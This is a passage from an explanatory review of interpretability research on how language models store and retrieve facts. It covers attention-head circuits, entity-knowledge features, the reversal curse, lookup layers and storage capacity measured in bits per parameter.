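The totals include tiny contributions from other words, and the subject figure for "games" is the total minus the relation's contribution. The relation alone would make the head favour "games", but the subject gives "basketball" a small advantage that puts it first in the total. Its lead is only 0.073, which would make "basketball" about 1.08 times as likely as "games" if no other component contributed. A lead of 5, built up over many components, would make it about 148 times as likely. Small contributions to the right answer can therefore add up to a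 confident prediction, while contributions to different wrong answers don't build up in the same way.

The researchers illustrate this with a test for whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and the answer is yes if the total exceeds 1.5. Neither circuit can do the task alone, but together they can, without a list of multiples of 6.

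Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, not counting a few components that lowered it. So 54% came from relation heads and MLP layers, which hardly distinguish the right answer from others that are plausible for the relation. The subject-specific part of the score therefore has to come mainly from subject heads and mixed heads.

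The high-scoring wrong answers fit this account. After "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranks France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium is the right type of answer for the relation, and Paris is a fact about the subject.

To check that each mechanism matters, the researchers removed its direct contribution to the final scores and measured the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. For prompts about countries, removing the subject heads raised the loss by 250% and removing the relation heads raised it by 710%. But removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17% for prompts about sports, and removing the relation heads raised it by only 11% for prompts about nutrients.

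These results come from a small set of common facts. Chughtai and his co-authors classed a head as a subject or relation head if one of those two sources contributed more than ten times as much as the other, and they describe the boundary around mixed heads as somewhat fuzzy. The arrangement also differed in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b, where a head that attended only to the relation could still pick out the right sport for a particular athlete. It could no longer do this when the researchers prevented the relation's words from attending to the subject, so some information about the athlete had already moved to those words.

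### Whether the model knows the subject

A lookup always returns something, even when the table has no row for the subject, so a model would benefit from a signal for whether it knows a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as a few active features from a large set. Some features became active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it didn't know.

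Strengthening the "unknown" features could make a chat model refuse questions about people whose facts it had stored, while strengthening the "known" features could make it invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The "unknown" features also reduced later heads' attention to the name, which suggests that the signal partly controls whether extraction happens. The researchers found these features in the base model, before chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing signal.

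Chughtai and colleagues may have come across something similar in Pythia. When they swapped the outputs of relation heads between prompts about different subjects, answers that had low probability often became more likely. They suggest that the swap changed some kind of confidence feature. Either way, retrieval seems to involve more than matching a key and returning its value.

### How the circuit forms in training

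Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed retrieval through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads. They examined 40 saved versions and the finished model, using ten relations with 12 to 20 facts each. For every version, they traced each word back to the components that contributed to it. They then sorted the heads by how widely each head contributed.

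The model learned facts about places faster than facts about people. It reached 80% accuracy on locations after about 100 billion tokens of training, and on names of people, such as authors and film directors, after about 290 billion. The researchers think this is because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which makes the right name harder to single out.

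The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423. Of these, general heads, which contribute throughout a sentence, increased from 94 to 233. Heads that contribute to the answers of one relation increased from 8 to 78, and heads that contribute only to particular answers increased from 11 to 99. General heads had a 95% chance of keeping their role from one saved version to the next, compared with 48% for answer-specific heads.

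This seems to show that general machinery appears first and narrow parts later, but the narrow parts are hard to interpret. A head counted as answer-specific if its contribution to a single fact exceeded a fixed threshold of 10%, so small fluctuations could move it in and out of the group. Such heads also can't be the main store of facts, because if each fact needed its own head, a model with 1,024 heads would run out after about a thousand facts.

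The MLP layers looked much steadier and mostly had general roles. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect their method, which treated each MLP layer as one unit. A layer with thousands of neurons will look general if its neurons have different narrow roles.

### Is the machinery shared across relations?

If every relation needed its own set of heads, a description of retrieval would grow with the number of relations, though not with the number of facts. The heads that Chughtai and colleagues examined in Pythia-2.8b seem to divide the work by subject matter:

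| Head | What it adds to the answer |
|---|---|
| Layer 17, head 2 | Countries and related facts, such as cities and currencies |
| Layer 13, head 31 | Possible answers for both sports and countries |
| Layer 23, head 22 | Countries and languages |
| Layer 22, head 15 | Sports and communication |
| Layer 22, head 17 | Basketball, but no other sport |

Most of these heads cover more than one relation, but none covers all ten. The last one is closer to a stored category than to a general routine. Retrieving countries and retrieving sports therefore share a pattern and some components, much as some heads that fetch capitals also serve other tasks.

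One head can still affect many facts. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave Pythia-1.4b false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They combined each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others to make 62,992 prompts. One head, which promoted geographical information, pushed the model towards the capital it had memorised. When they multiplied that head's output by −0.7, the model gave the false capital 88% of the time and the memorised one 4%.

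So a single number controlled whether the model used its memory for nearly every country. Nobody had to identify how the model stored Warsaw or Lima, which is the kind of separation between retrieval and stored facts that a compact account predicts. But reversing a head also makes it work against the memorised answer, so this doesn't show that the model retrieves all its capitals through that head. Making the model prefer the memorised answer was harder, and Yu and colleagues say the mechanism doesn't necessarily generalise well.

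The components that retrieve a fact may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers are central to recall in GPT-type models, while recall in Qwen-type models depends more on attention. Each family may need its own description of the retrieval machinery, even if the general steps are the same.

### Facts that work in only one direction

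Language models often can't use a fact in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% when the question named the parent and asked for the child. They also found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" didn't learn to answer questions that depended on "B is A".

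The associative memory shows why this could happen. With $W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$, multiplying $W$ by a subject's key returns its value. The reverse lookup would need the transpose of the same matrix:

$$W^\top v_i = k_i\,(v_i \cdot v_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} k_j\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The entries of $W$ therefore contain the reverse pairing, but the network only ever multiplies by $W$. Chughtai and colleagues similarly argue that, in the circuit they traced, training on "A is B" strengthens the lookup from the words for A to an output of B but leaves any lookup from B to A unchanged. Models also usually represent a word differently when they read it and when they output it. The researchers call this evidence indirect and suggestive, and they didn't test it by training models on reversed facts.

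One-way lookup can increase how much a model has to store. A list of 200 countries and their capitals takes about 1,245 bits and can be used to look up either the capital or the country. A model that stores each direction separately could need twice that, even though the second direction adds no new information.

### Questions with two steps

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model must find Texas and then Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B does this in a single pass, without writing out the intermediate step. The paper builds its circuits from individual neurons, whereas many researchers use sparse-autoencoder features because they expect neurons to be too hard to interpret.

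They had first tested their method on grammar, where the model has to match a verb to its subject. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of this behaviour, and circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly claims that people can interpret the original network's keys and values nearly as easily as autoencoder features.

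For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. From these, the researchers picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to. The groups correspond to "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", saying a capital, and saying "Austin".

They then raised or lowered each group's activity. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, so the model seems to use Texas as an intermediate step. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer. In most of a wider set of 50 questions, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. This is more evidence that some of the machinery is shared, since the same neuron mattered for many capitals.

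Two-step questions may require a model to store the same fact in more than one layer. A model runs through its layers once for each word it produces. If the prompt mentions Texas, the middle layers can add facts about Texas to that word's vector. If the prompt mentions only Dallas, "Texas" appears partway through the network, and the model can't go back to an earlier layer to look up the state's capital, so some later layer must hold that fact. In the circuit for Dallas, the neurons that promote "Austin" are in layers 30 and 31, near the end. Arora and colleagues did not test whether these later layers repeat facts that earlier layers also store.

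A second copy would help explain why models did far better on two-step questions when the link was a country than when it was a year. Countries come up often as links, so training may have given models second copies of facts about countries but not of facts about years. A model that writes out the intermediate step doesn't need the second copy, because the link is then in the text and the model can start again from its first layer. That would also explain why the gap shrank when models wrote out their reasoning, though the results don't rule out other causes, such as the model failing to find the link in the first place.

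## Attempts to read the lookup step itself

Tracing narrows down where a model looks up a fact, but it doesn't explain how the neurons there turn a name into an answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain this, neuron by neuron, for facts about which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The team says it "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of this goal, but it ruled out some simple mechanisms and argued that a pure lookup may have no readable steps.

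### Reducing the model to five layers

The Google DeepMind team chose sports because one part of an athlete's name, such as "Jordan", rarely identifies the sport, so a model has to combine the first name and surname before it can look up the answer. Earlier research suggested that models do this in early MLP layers with a lot of superposition, which the team wanted to study. They used Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could do the task well for many athletes.

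Each prompt opened with a solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then asked about another athlete. The example made the model much more accurate, and golf didn't favour any of the three possible answers (baseball, basketball and American football). The team took athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Without a threshold, a thousand athletes the model knew nothing about could have added about 333 lucky guesses.

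The researchers then removed parts of the model and checked how many sports it still got right. They began at the end of the process, replacing each component's output with its output for an athlete in a different sport. A few attention heads had most of the direct effect on the answer. The most important, head 20 of layer 16, attends to the last token of the athlete's name. They could replace everything from that point on with a linear classifier built, without any training, from the head's weights and the model's scores for the three sports.

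The same classifier also worked on much earlier layers, reaching about 90% accuracy by layer 6. It still worked fairly well when the model saw only the athlete's name, so the model seems to look up the sport whether or not the question mentions sport. Removing attention from layer 2 onwards did little harm, but removing it in layer 0 or layer 1 did severe damage because those layers combine the parts of the name.

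| What remains of the model | Sports correct |
|---|---|
| The full model | 100% |
| A linear classifier in place of the later layers | 98% |
| Also only the name as input and no attention from layer 2, reading the sport after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, reading the sport after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% |
| The final reduced model, for names of two tokens only | 86% |

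The full model scores 100% because the team kept only athletes it got right, so the final reduced model loses about one in seven of the answers the team set out to explain. The reduced model's input is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in total, turn this sum into a vector from which the sport can be read. That is about 33 neurons per athlete, enough that many different mechanisms could produce the same answers.

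### Neurons that detect a full name

No linear formula can turn the sum of two name vectors into the right sport for every athlete. Any linear score $f$ satisfies

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}),$$

because both sides add up the same four name vectors. If a high score means basketball and both real players have one, then Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan must have one too. The lookup therefore has to depend on the non-linear part of the neurons.

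The simplest way to do this is with a neuron that detects both names at once. It could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(m + j - 1)$, where $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael, $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. A separate neuron for each athlete would involve no superposition, so the team tested a version in which many neurons detect such combinations independently. Each neuron would work directly from the name and add every fact the model has stored about the athlete. The team called this single-step detokenisation.

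If this were right, the five layers wouldn't need each other's results. The researchers replaced what each layer passes to each later layer with its average, and this significantly hurt the model's performance, especially for layer 2. A slightly different version is consistent with this result, because layer 2 could make the same fixed change to every name and later layers could depend on that change.

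The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete. The team found nine facts that the model had stored about Michael Jordan, such as his shirt number and the league he played in. It then ablated each neuron separately and compared the effects across facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics he played in. The test covered only one athlete, and other neurons may have compensated for the ablated one, but a mechanism this simple should still have produced correlated effects.

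The third test measured where the combination happens. For a neuron's activity $E$, the researchers calculated

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other, Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other}) + E(\text{neither name}).$$

This equals 1 for a neuron that detects both names, 0 for one that responds linearly to each, and −1 for one that responds to either. Among neurons that directly affect the answer, the neuron's own non-linear step typically produced only about 23% of the total. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers must have combined the names. The team cautioned that the experiment involved many subjective choices, although the result held when they varied them.

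### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The team's other main hypothesis was hash and lookup. A hash function turns an input into something that looks random, so even similar inputs have unrelated outputs. Under this hypothesis, the first few layers give each full name a vector nearly perpendicular to every other, and later layers map these vectors to facts. A neuron for baseball could then use the sum of all baseball players' vectors as its input weights, without also responding to other people who share part of a player's name.

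Scrambling wouldn't require knowledge of athletes, and even a layer with random weights should do it fairly well. If the early layers did nothing else, a classifier couldn't predict an athlete's sport from their outputs. Classifiers trained on 80% of the names and tested on the other 20% improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. Scrambling alone should also affect famous and invented names alike, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for famous names.

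The team did find that the layers break up the sum of names. It measured how far each layer's output departed from the equation for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and most outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to losing the linear pattern completely. The residual stream, which also carries the original sum forward, was about 30% of the way there after layer 2 and 50% after layer 6.

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 looked like part of a lookup. It was more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete about 89% of the time, and replacing its activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly strengthens a baseball signal that is already present, but it still separated the two groups 83% of the time after the researchers removed the directions that carry that signal. On Wikipedia text it also responded to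 "External" in the heading "External Links", so it isn't purely a baseball neuron.

The evidence rules out pure scrambling followed by pure lookup. The team thought a mixture was plausible, in which the early layers scramble names while also starting to look up sports, but found this very hard to test. In one experiment, the researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything it shared with the other 1,500 or so, and the baseball neuron still separated the groups about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This seemed to support a mixture, but they later realised it was weak evidence, because 1,500 noisy examples don't fully capture a shared "plays baseball" direction, and some of it could have survived the removal.

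Google DeepMind also suggested, without testing it, that the network might resemble bagging, which adds up the outputs of many weak, unrelated classifiers. For example, if 1,001 independent neurons each favoured the right one of two sports 55% of the time, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time. The five layers can't all be voting independently, because they depend on each other's results, but neurons within a layer might be.

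### Why a lookup might have no readable steps

After these results, the team argued that a full explanation may not exist. Interpretability researchers usually explain a network by finding meaningful intermediate steps. For example, an image classifier might detect edges, combine them into shapes and then recognise a wheel. A pure memorisation task has no relevant macrofeatures, so the model's intermediate states can represent only general features that don't help, such as "first name is George", or arbitrary mixtures of individual examples.

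The team describes an imaginary neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. The network's answer is a sum of such lists of outputs, and training has produced lists whose sum favours the right sport for every athlete. If each neuron can only be described by its list, the only complete explanation of the network is the table of athletes and sports.

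Explaining a lookup can mean explaining why each entry has its value or how the layer encodes the table. The argument works for the entries, because nothing about the name "George Brett" explains why he played baseball. It is weaker for the encoding, because a layer can store an arbitrary table by a simple method even if none of its neurons corresponds to a useful general feature.

The argument also relies on the assumption that a feature that doesn't predict the answer can't be a meaningful step towards it. A spreadsheet row number doesn't predict the row's contents, but it helps you find them. The feature "first name is George" could work the same way if the model combined it with the surname to find the right entry.

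The team leaves open whether other kinds of explanation could work. It suggests looking for structure in how a network organises its lookup, or asking which training examples led to an answer. But it sees no efficient way to search through possible structures, because researchers can replace each failed hypothesis with a similar one that is harder to test. It also doubts that an explanation such as bagging would be useful without meaningful intermediate steps.

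### Lookup layers built by hand

Researchers have since written down layers that store arbitrary tables by simple methods. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, give one in which every step is readable. Take three tokens, and let the input for the ordered pair $(i, j)$ have 1 in position $i$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the six possible pairs have these arbitrary values:

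| | Second token 1 | Second token 2 | Second token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token 1 | | 4 | 7 |
| First token 2 | 2 | | 8 |
| First token 3 | 5 | 1 | |

The layer stores the values, with their signs reversed, in a grid of weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 & -7 \\ -2 & 0 & -8 \\ -5 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To look up the pair (1, 3), it multiplies $A$ by the input $(1, 0, -1)$, which gives $(7, 6, -5)$. ReLU turns the same input into $(1, 0, 0)$. Multiplying these two results position by position gives $(7, 0, 0)$, which adds up to 7, the right value.

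In this layer, the first token selects a row and the second selects a column. A pure lookup can therefore have readable steps, even though neither token predicts the value by itself. Only the six values have no shorter description. But this method needs a weight for every possible pair. With 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames, it would need a million weights to store the sports of 1,500 athletes, so training is unlikely to produce it.

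Dugan and colleagues also give a method for nearly any set of inputs. It chooses one part of the layer at random and then finds the remaining weights by solving a set of linear equations,

$$M\,a = o.$$

The grid $M$ depends only on the inputs and the random choices, the list $o$ contains the values to store, and $a$ contains the weights to find. Changing a fact changes only $o$, but solving the equations again may change many of the weights.

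### Many pairs in one grid of numbers

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed a grid that stores many more pairs than it has rows or columns. It uses the Hebbian memory $W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$, with random vectors of length 1 for the keys and values. Suppose the vectors have 1,000 numbers each and the table pairs 10,000 subjects with 10,000 different answers. The whole method has three steps:

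1. Generate a random vector for every subject and every answer.
2. Add up the products of the paired vectors to make $W$, which has a million entries.
3. To look up a subject, multiply $W$ by its vector and choose the answer whose vector matches the result best.

To check that this works, compare the score of the right answer with the score of any wrong one. Nichani and his co-authors show that the difference averages 1, and that its variance with $N$ pairs and vectors of $d$ numbers is

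$$\frac{2}{d} + \frac{1}{d^2} + \frac{2(N-2)}{d^2}.$$

In this example the variance is about 0.022, so the standard deviation is about 0.15. A wrong answer scores higher than the right one only if interference from the other facts lowers the difference between their scores by almost seven standard deviations. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, the chance that this happens in at least one of the approximately 100 million comparisons between right and wrong answers is less than one in a thousand. With exactly perpendicular keys, the grid could hold only 1,000 pairs.

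The three steps, the starting number for the random generator and the list of pairs completely explain these million weights, because they are enough to rebuild every weight exactly. The list takes about 118,000 bits, and the rest fits in a few lines. But no one could read a fact from a single weight, because each fact contributes only about 1% of a weight's typical size. Someone who had the grid without the keys would probably see only noise. A short explanation of the weights can therefore be very hard to find from the weights themselves.

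This simple memory struggles when many subjects share an answer, as athletes do. If the 10,000 subjects had only three answers between them, interference would add a typical error of about 1.8 to each answer's score, compared with a signal of 1. Nichani and colleagues show that an MLP layer can avoid this problem. Its first set of weights, which is random, and its non-linear step together roughly raise the similarity between two keys to a power. Two random keys of 1,000 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.03, and cubing this reduces it to about 0.00003. The second set of weights stores the table.

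The same method can store facts that depend on a pair of inputs. In the transformer that Nichani and colleagues constructed, attention adds the vectors for the subject and the relation, and the MLP layer maps their sum to the answer. The five Pythia layers have a similar task, since their input is the sum of the vectors for a first name and a surname. Hash and lookup is also close to this design, because random weights scramble the input and later weights store the table.

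### Whether trained layers work this way

The constructions show that a lookup layer can have a short explanation, but a layer that came out of training may not. The memory formula that Garcia and colleagues derived for MLP layers helps to show why. For an input $z$, it gives the layer's output as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\, K(x_i, z),$$

where $x_i$ is one of $F$ stored inputs, $y_i$ is the layer's output for it, and $K$ measures how similar two inputs are after the layer's neurons have processed them. If the weights that prepare the inputs are random, $K$ has a short description. If training has fitted those weights to particular facts, $K$ contains part of the table as well, and the method and contents are no longer separate.

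The results from Pythia suggest that this has happened to some extent. Its early layers respond differently to names the model knows and already contain some information about sport. The Google DeepMind team expected this, because further training would tend to adapt even a perfectly random scrambling layer to the names it sees most. The best construction Garcia and colleagues found needs roughly 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer to store the same facts, so training must be using something that the construction leaves out.

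Neither group of theorists claims to have explained a real language model. Nichani and colleagues left open whether larger models use similar memories, and the analysis by Garcia and colleagues covers constructed layers in one-layer transformers. Work on trained models has had more success identifying the results of a lookup than explaining the lookup itself. For example, Arora and colleagues identified the neurons for Texas in the Dallas question, but this doesn't explain how the weights connect Dallas to Texas.

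Researchers can partly read the lookup step when a model uses rules of thumb, because these involve general features they can look for. Nichani and colleagues saw a simple case when they trained a small model on invented facts with four relations and eight possible answers for each. The model first learned which answers suited each relation and guessed among them, as if it answered a question about France's capital with the capital of a random country. It learned which subject went with which answer only later, and describing that knowledge takes a table of the pairs rather than a short rule.

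The Google DeepMind team also trained small networks to match pairs of integers with random labels. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers had generated all the data. After six or seven person-months, the team recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector of facts, and studying how later layers use that vector. The team thought the lookup might be fundamentally uninterpretable but said it was far from being able to rule out an explanation.

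One of the researchers later described the results as fairly negative, and as a reason to move away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. He suggested alternatives such as transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using features that are easier to interpret.

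## Counting stored facts in bits per parameter

Researchers can measure how much a lookup table holds even if they can't read it. They invent facts whose information content they know exactly, train a model on them and check how many bits it learns. Dividing the number of bits learned by the number of parameters gives a storage rate in bits per parameter, which helps estimate how many parameters a given set of facts takes up.

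### How many bits a fact takes

The information in a fact is the conditional entropy of its value, given the subject, the relation and everything else that bears on the answer. If the value is equally likely to be any of $D$ options, this is $\log_2 D$ bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to generate biographies of invented people:

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
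|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | Depends on the employer | 0 |

Each person therefore takes about 47.6 bits. The city of work adds nothing, because a model that has stored the location of each of the 263 employers can derive the city from the employer. The model also has to learn which people exist. If 100,000 names come from 160 million possible ones, this takes roughly another 10.6 bits per person.

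A model can store part of a fact. If it gives the right birth city a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored 6.64 of the 7.64 bits.

The number of bits sets a minimum size for the model. Suppose a model has $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each, so that its weights have at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings. Facts that amount to $B$ bits can form $2^B$ different tables, and the model needs a different setting for each one, so

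$$bP \ge B.$$

In practice, training uses only some of the bits in each weight. If it stores $R$ bits per parameter, the model needs at least $B/R$ parameters. Garcia and colleagues assumed a constant $R$ when they derived their minimum model size, and the experiments below are attempts to measure it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the same relation to estimate the size of models whose weights aren't public.

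Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the bound holds only for tables chosen at random. An engineer could build one particular table into a network's design, and the network would then need no parameters to store it.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, in varied wording. The fullest models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models that needed to store 1.8 bits per parameter or less learned nearly everything. In a second dataset, the peak rate stayed at 2 bits per parameter or above when the researchers changed the number of attributes, the length of the values and the number of options.

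The rate depended heavily on repetition. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Numerical precision mattered less. The researchers trained with 16-bit numbers, and rounding the finished weights to 8 bits barely lowered the rate. Rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

With 1,000 appearances per fact, even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, which fits with the head in GPT-2 small that seemed to store part of the table of capitals. With 100 appearances, removing the MLP layers lowered the rate by a factor of more than 1.5, so MLP layers may learn facts faster. Allen-Zhu and Li also mention an unpublished experiment in which removing the last layer of a nearly full model often destroyed much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. If they are right,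 researchers can't delete a layer to measure how many facts it holds.

Other text in the training data can also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. The researchers mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, its storage rate fell by a factor of 20. When the additional text instead repeated the biographies of the same 1,000 people, the rate didn't fall. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the 20-fold drop to a 2-fold drop. A web address at the top of a page might help in the same way.

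Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believed was more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They put those sources at about 20.5 billion words, so the comparison assumes an average of less than 0.7 bits of new knowledge per word, which they didn't measure. The abstract of the conference version of *Physics of Language Models* omits the comparison.

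### Random strings and the 3.6-bit figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher rate by training models on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 options. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. The researchers used the probabilities that a trained model gave to each token to calculate how many bits a compression program would need to encode the strings with the model's help. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored.

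As the researchers added more strings, the total information stored rose to a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little storage. The researchers describe these figures as lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible weights.

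Longer training could explain some of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Each model trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 36,000 strings, so with a dataset of that size it would train on each string about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each fact in the biographies. A model trained on the biographies also uses some of its capacity to learn how their sentences are worded.

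### When memory fills up

With real text, a model can often predict a passage it hasn't memorised. To separate memorisation from generalisation, Morris and colleagues used a larger reference model trained on much more text. If the smaller model encodes a passage in fewer bits than the reference model, they count the difference as memorisation. They count anything the reference model predicts equally well as generalisation.

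As the researchers added web text, memorisation rose until the dataset was about as large as the model's capacity, then fell while the models got better at predicting unseen text. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. With enough data, the models reproduced passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. Some unusual passages remained memorised, though. In one model that had run out of capacity, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew.

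Real language models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token.

However, a model can generalise before it reaches its storage capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime, as hours do on a clock. A model can answer the training questions correctly by memorising the answers or by learning the rule. To measure capacity, they also trained models on random answers, which follow no rule, and found that the models stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. For the prime 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, which a model of about 55,000 parameters could store at this rate.

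For several primes, small models learned the rule immediately even though they had enough room to memorise every answer. Larger models memorised the answers first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the answers and learning the rule. Larger models memorise faster, so above a certain size they finish memorising first. These results come from tiny models on a task with an exact rule, unlike most text. Still, they show that we can't infer what a model has memorised from its spare capacity. The race doesn't occur with arbitrary facts, which have no rule to learn.

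### Real facts and duplicate storage

Lu, Li and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, 2024) used real facts from a commercial table of 10 million companies, with fields such as the founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could recall at least 95%. For models of up to 500 million parameters, capacity grew in proportion to size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise facts accurately.

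They then repeated the experiment with Wikidata. They estimated that storing all its roughly 15 billion facts would take a model of about 1,000 billion parameters, trained for 100 passes. That is about 67 parameters per fact, so even facts of 20 bits each would use only about 0.3 bits per parameter. The estimate leaves out the embedding table, which holds the vector for each token in the vocabulary.

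Lu and colleagues also found that models store some information twice. They trained models to name a company's legal representative and to name the company given its representative. The models did about as well when the two directions covered the same companies as when they covered different ones, so knowing a fact in one direction didn't help with the other. Models also didn't save space on facts they could have calculated, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. They did save space on closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type.

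Because of this duplication, a model may need more than $B/R$ parameters.

### Newer measurements

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether storage grows in proportion to model size. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts to find the smallest residual-stream width at which a model could learn all of them. This minimum width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For the largest set of facts, the attention and MLP layers had 4,617 weights in total.

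The counting bound shows that these weights can't hold the facts. Each answer is one of 16,640 entities, so the facts amount to about 700,000 bits, or about 152 bits for each of the 4,617 weights, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the facts must be in the embedding table, which has a separate vector for every entity and contains 99% of the parameters. Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters and got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes.

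They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while reducing the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which made the embedding table much smaller. The minimum width rose from 6 to 45. Counting every parameter, the rate was about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and 1.8 with the small one, so it stayed near 2 even when most of the parameters were in the attention and MLP layers. Real language models have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens, so they can't give every person their own row in the embedding table.

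Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can store $N$ facts with roughly $\sqrt{N}$ parameters. By the counting bound, storing a million one-bit facts in about 1,000 parameters would take 1,000 bits per parameter. Real weights have 16 or 32 bits, so the proof can't be used to estimate how much they can store.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures storage in an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, and its real capacity may be higher. The paper also shows how a method can miss storage. Before training, a smaller Qwen model needed 1,068 bits to encode a random string that contains only 704, presumably because its predictions favored ordinary language. After training, it needed about 840 bits for strings it hadn't seen. But with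 the largest dataset, every training string still took at least 704 bits, so the method recorded no storage.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found a lower rate, between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter. They trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some of which appeared far more often than others. They also found that a model trained on one set of sequences learned an entirely new set with fewer repetitions. The largest one-layer model learned some new sequences after seeing them once.

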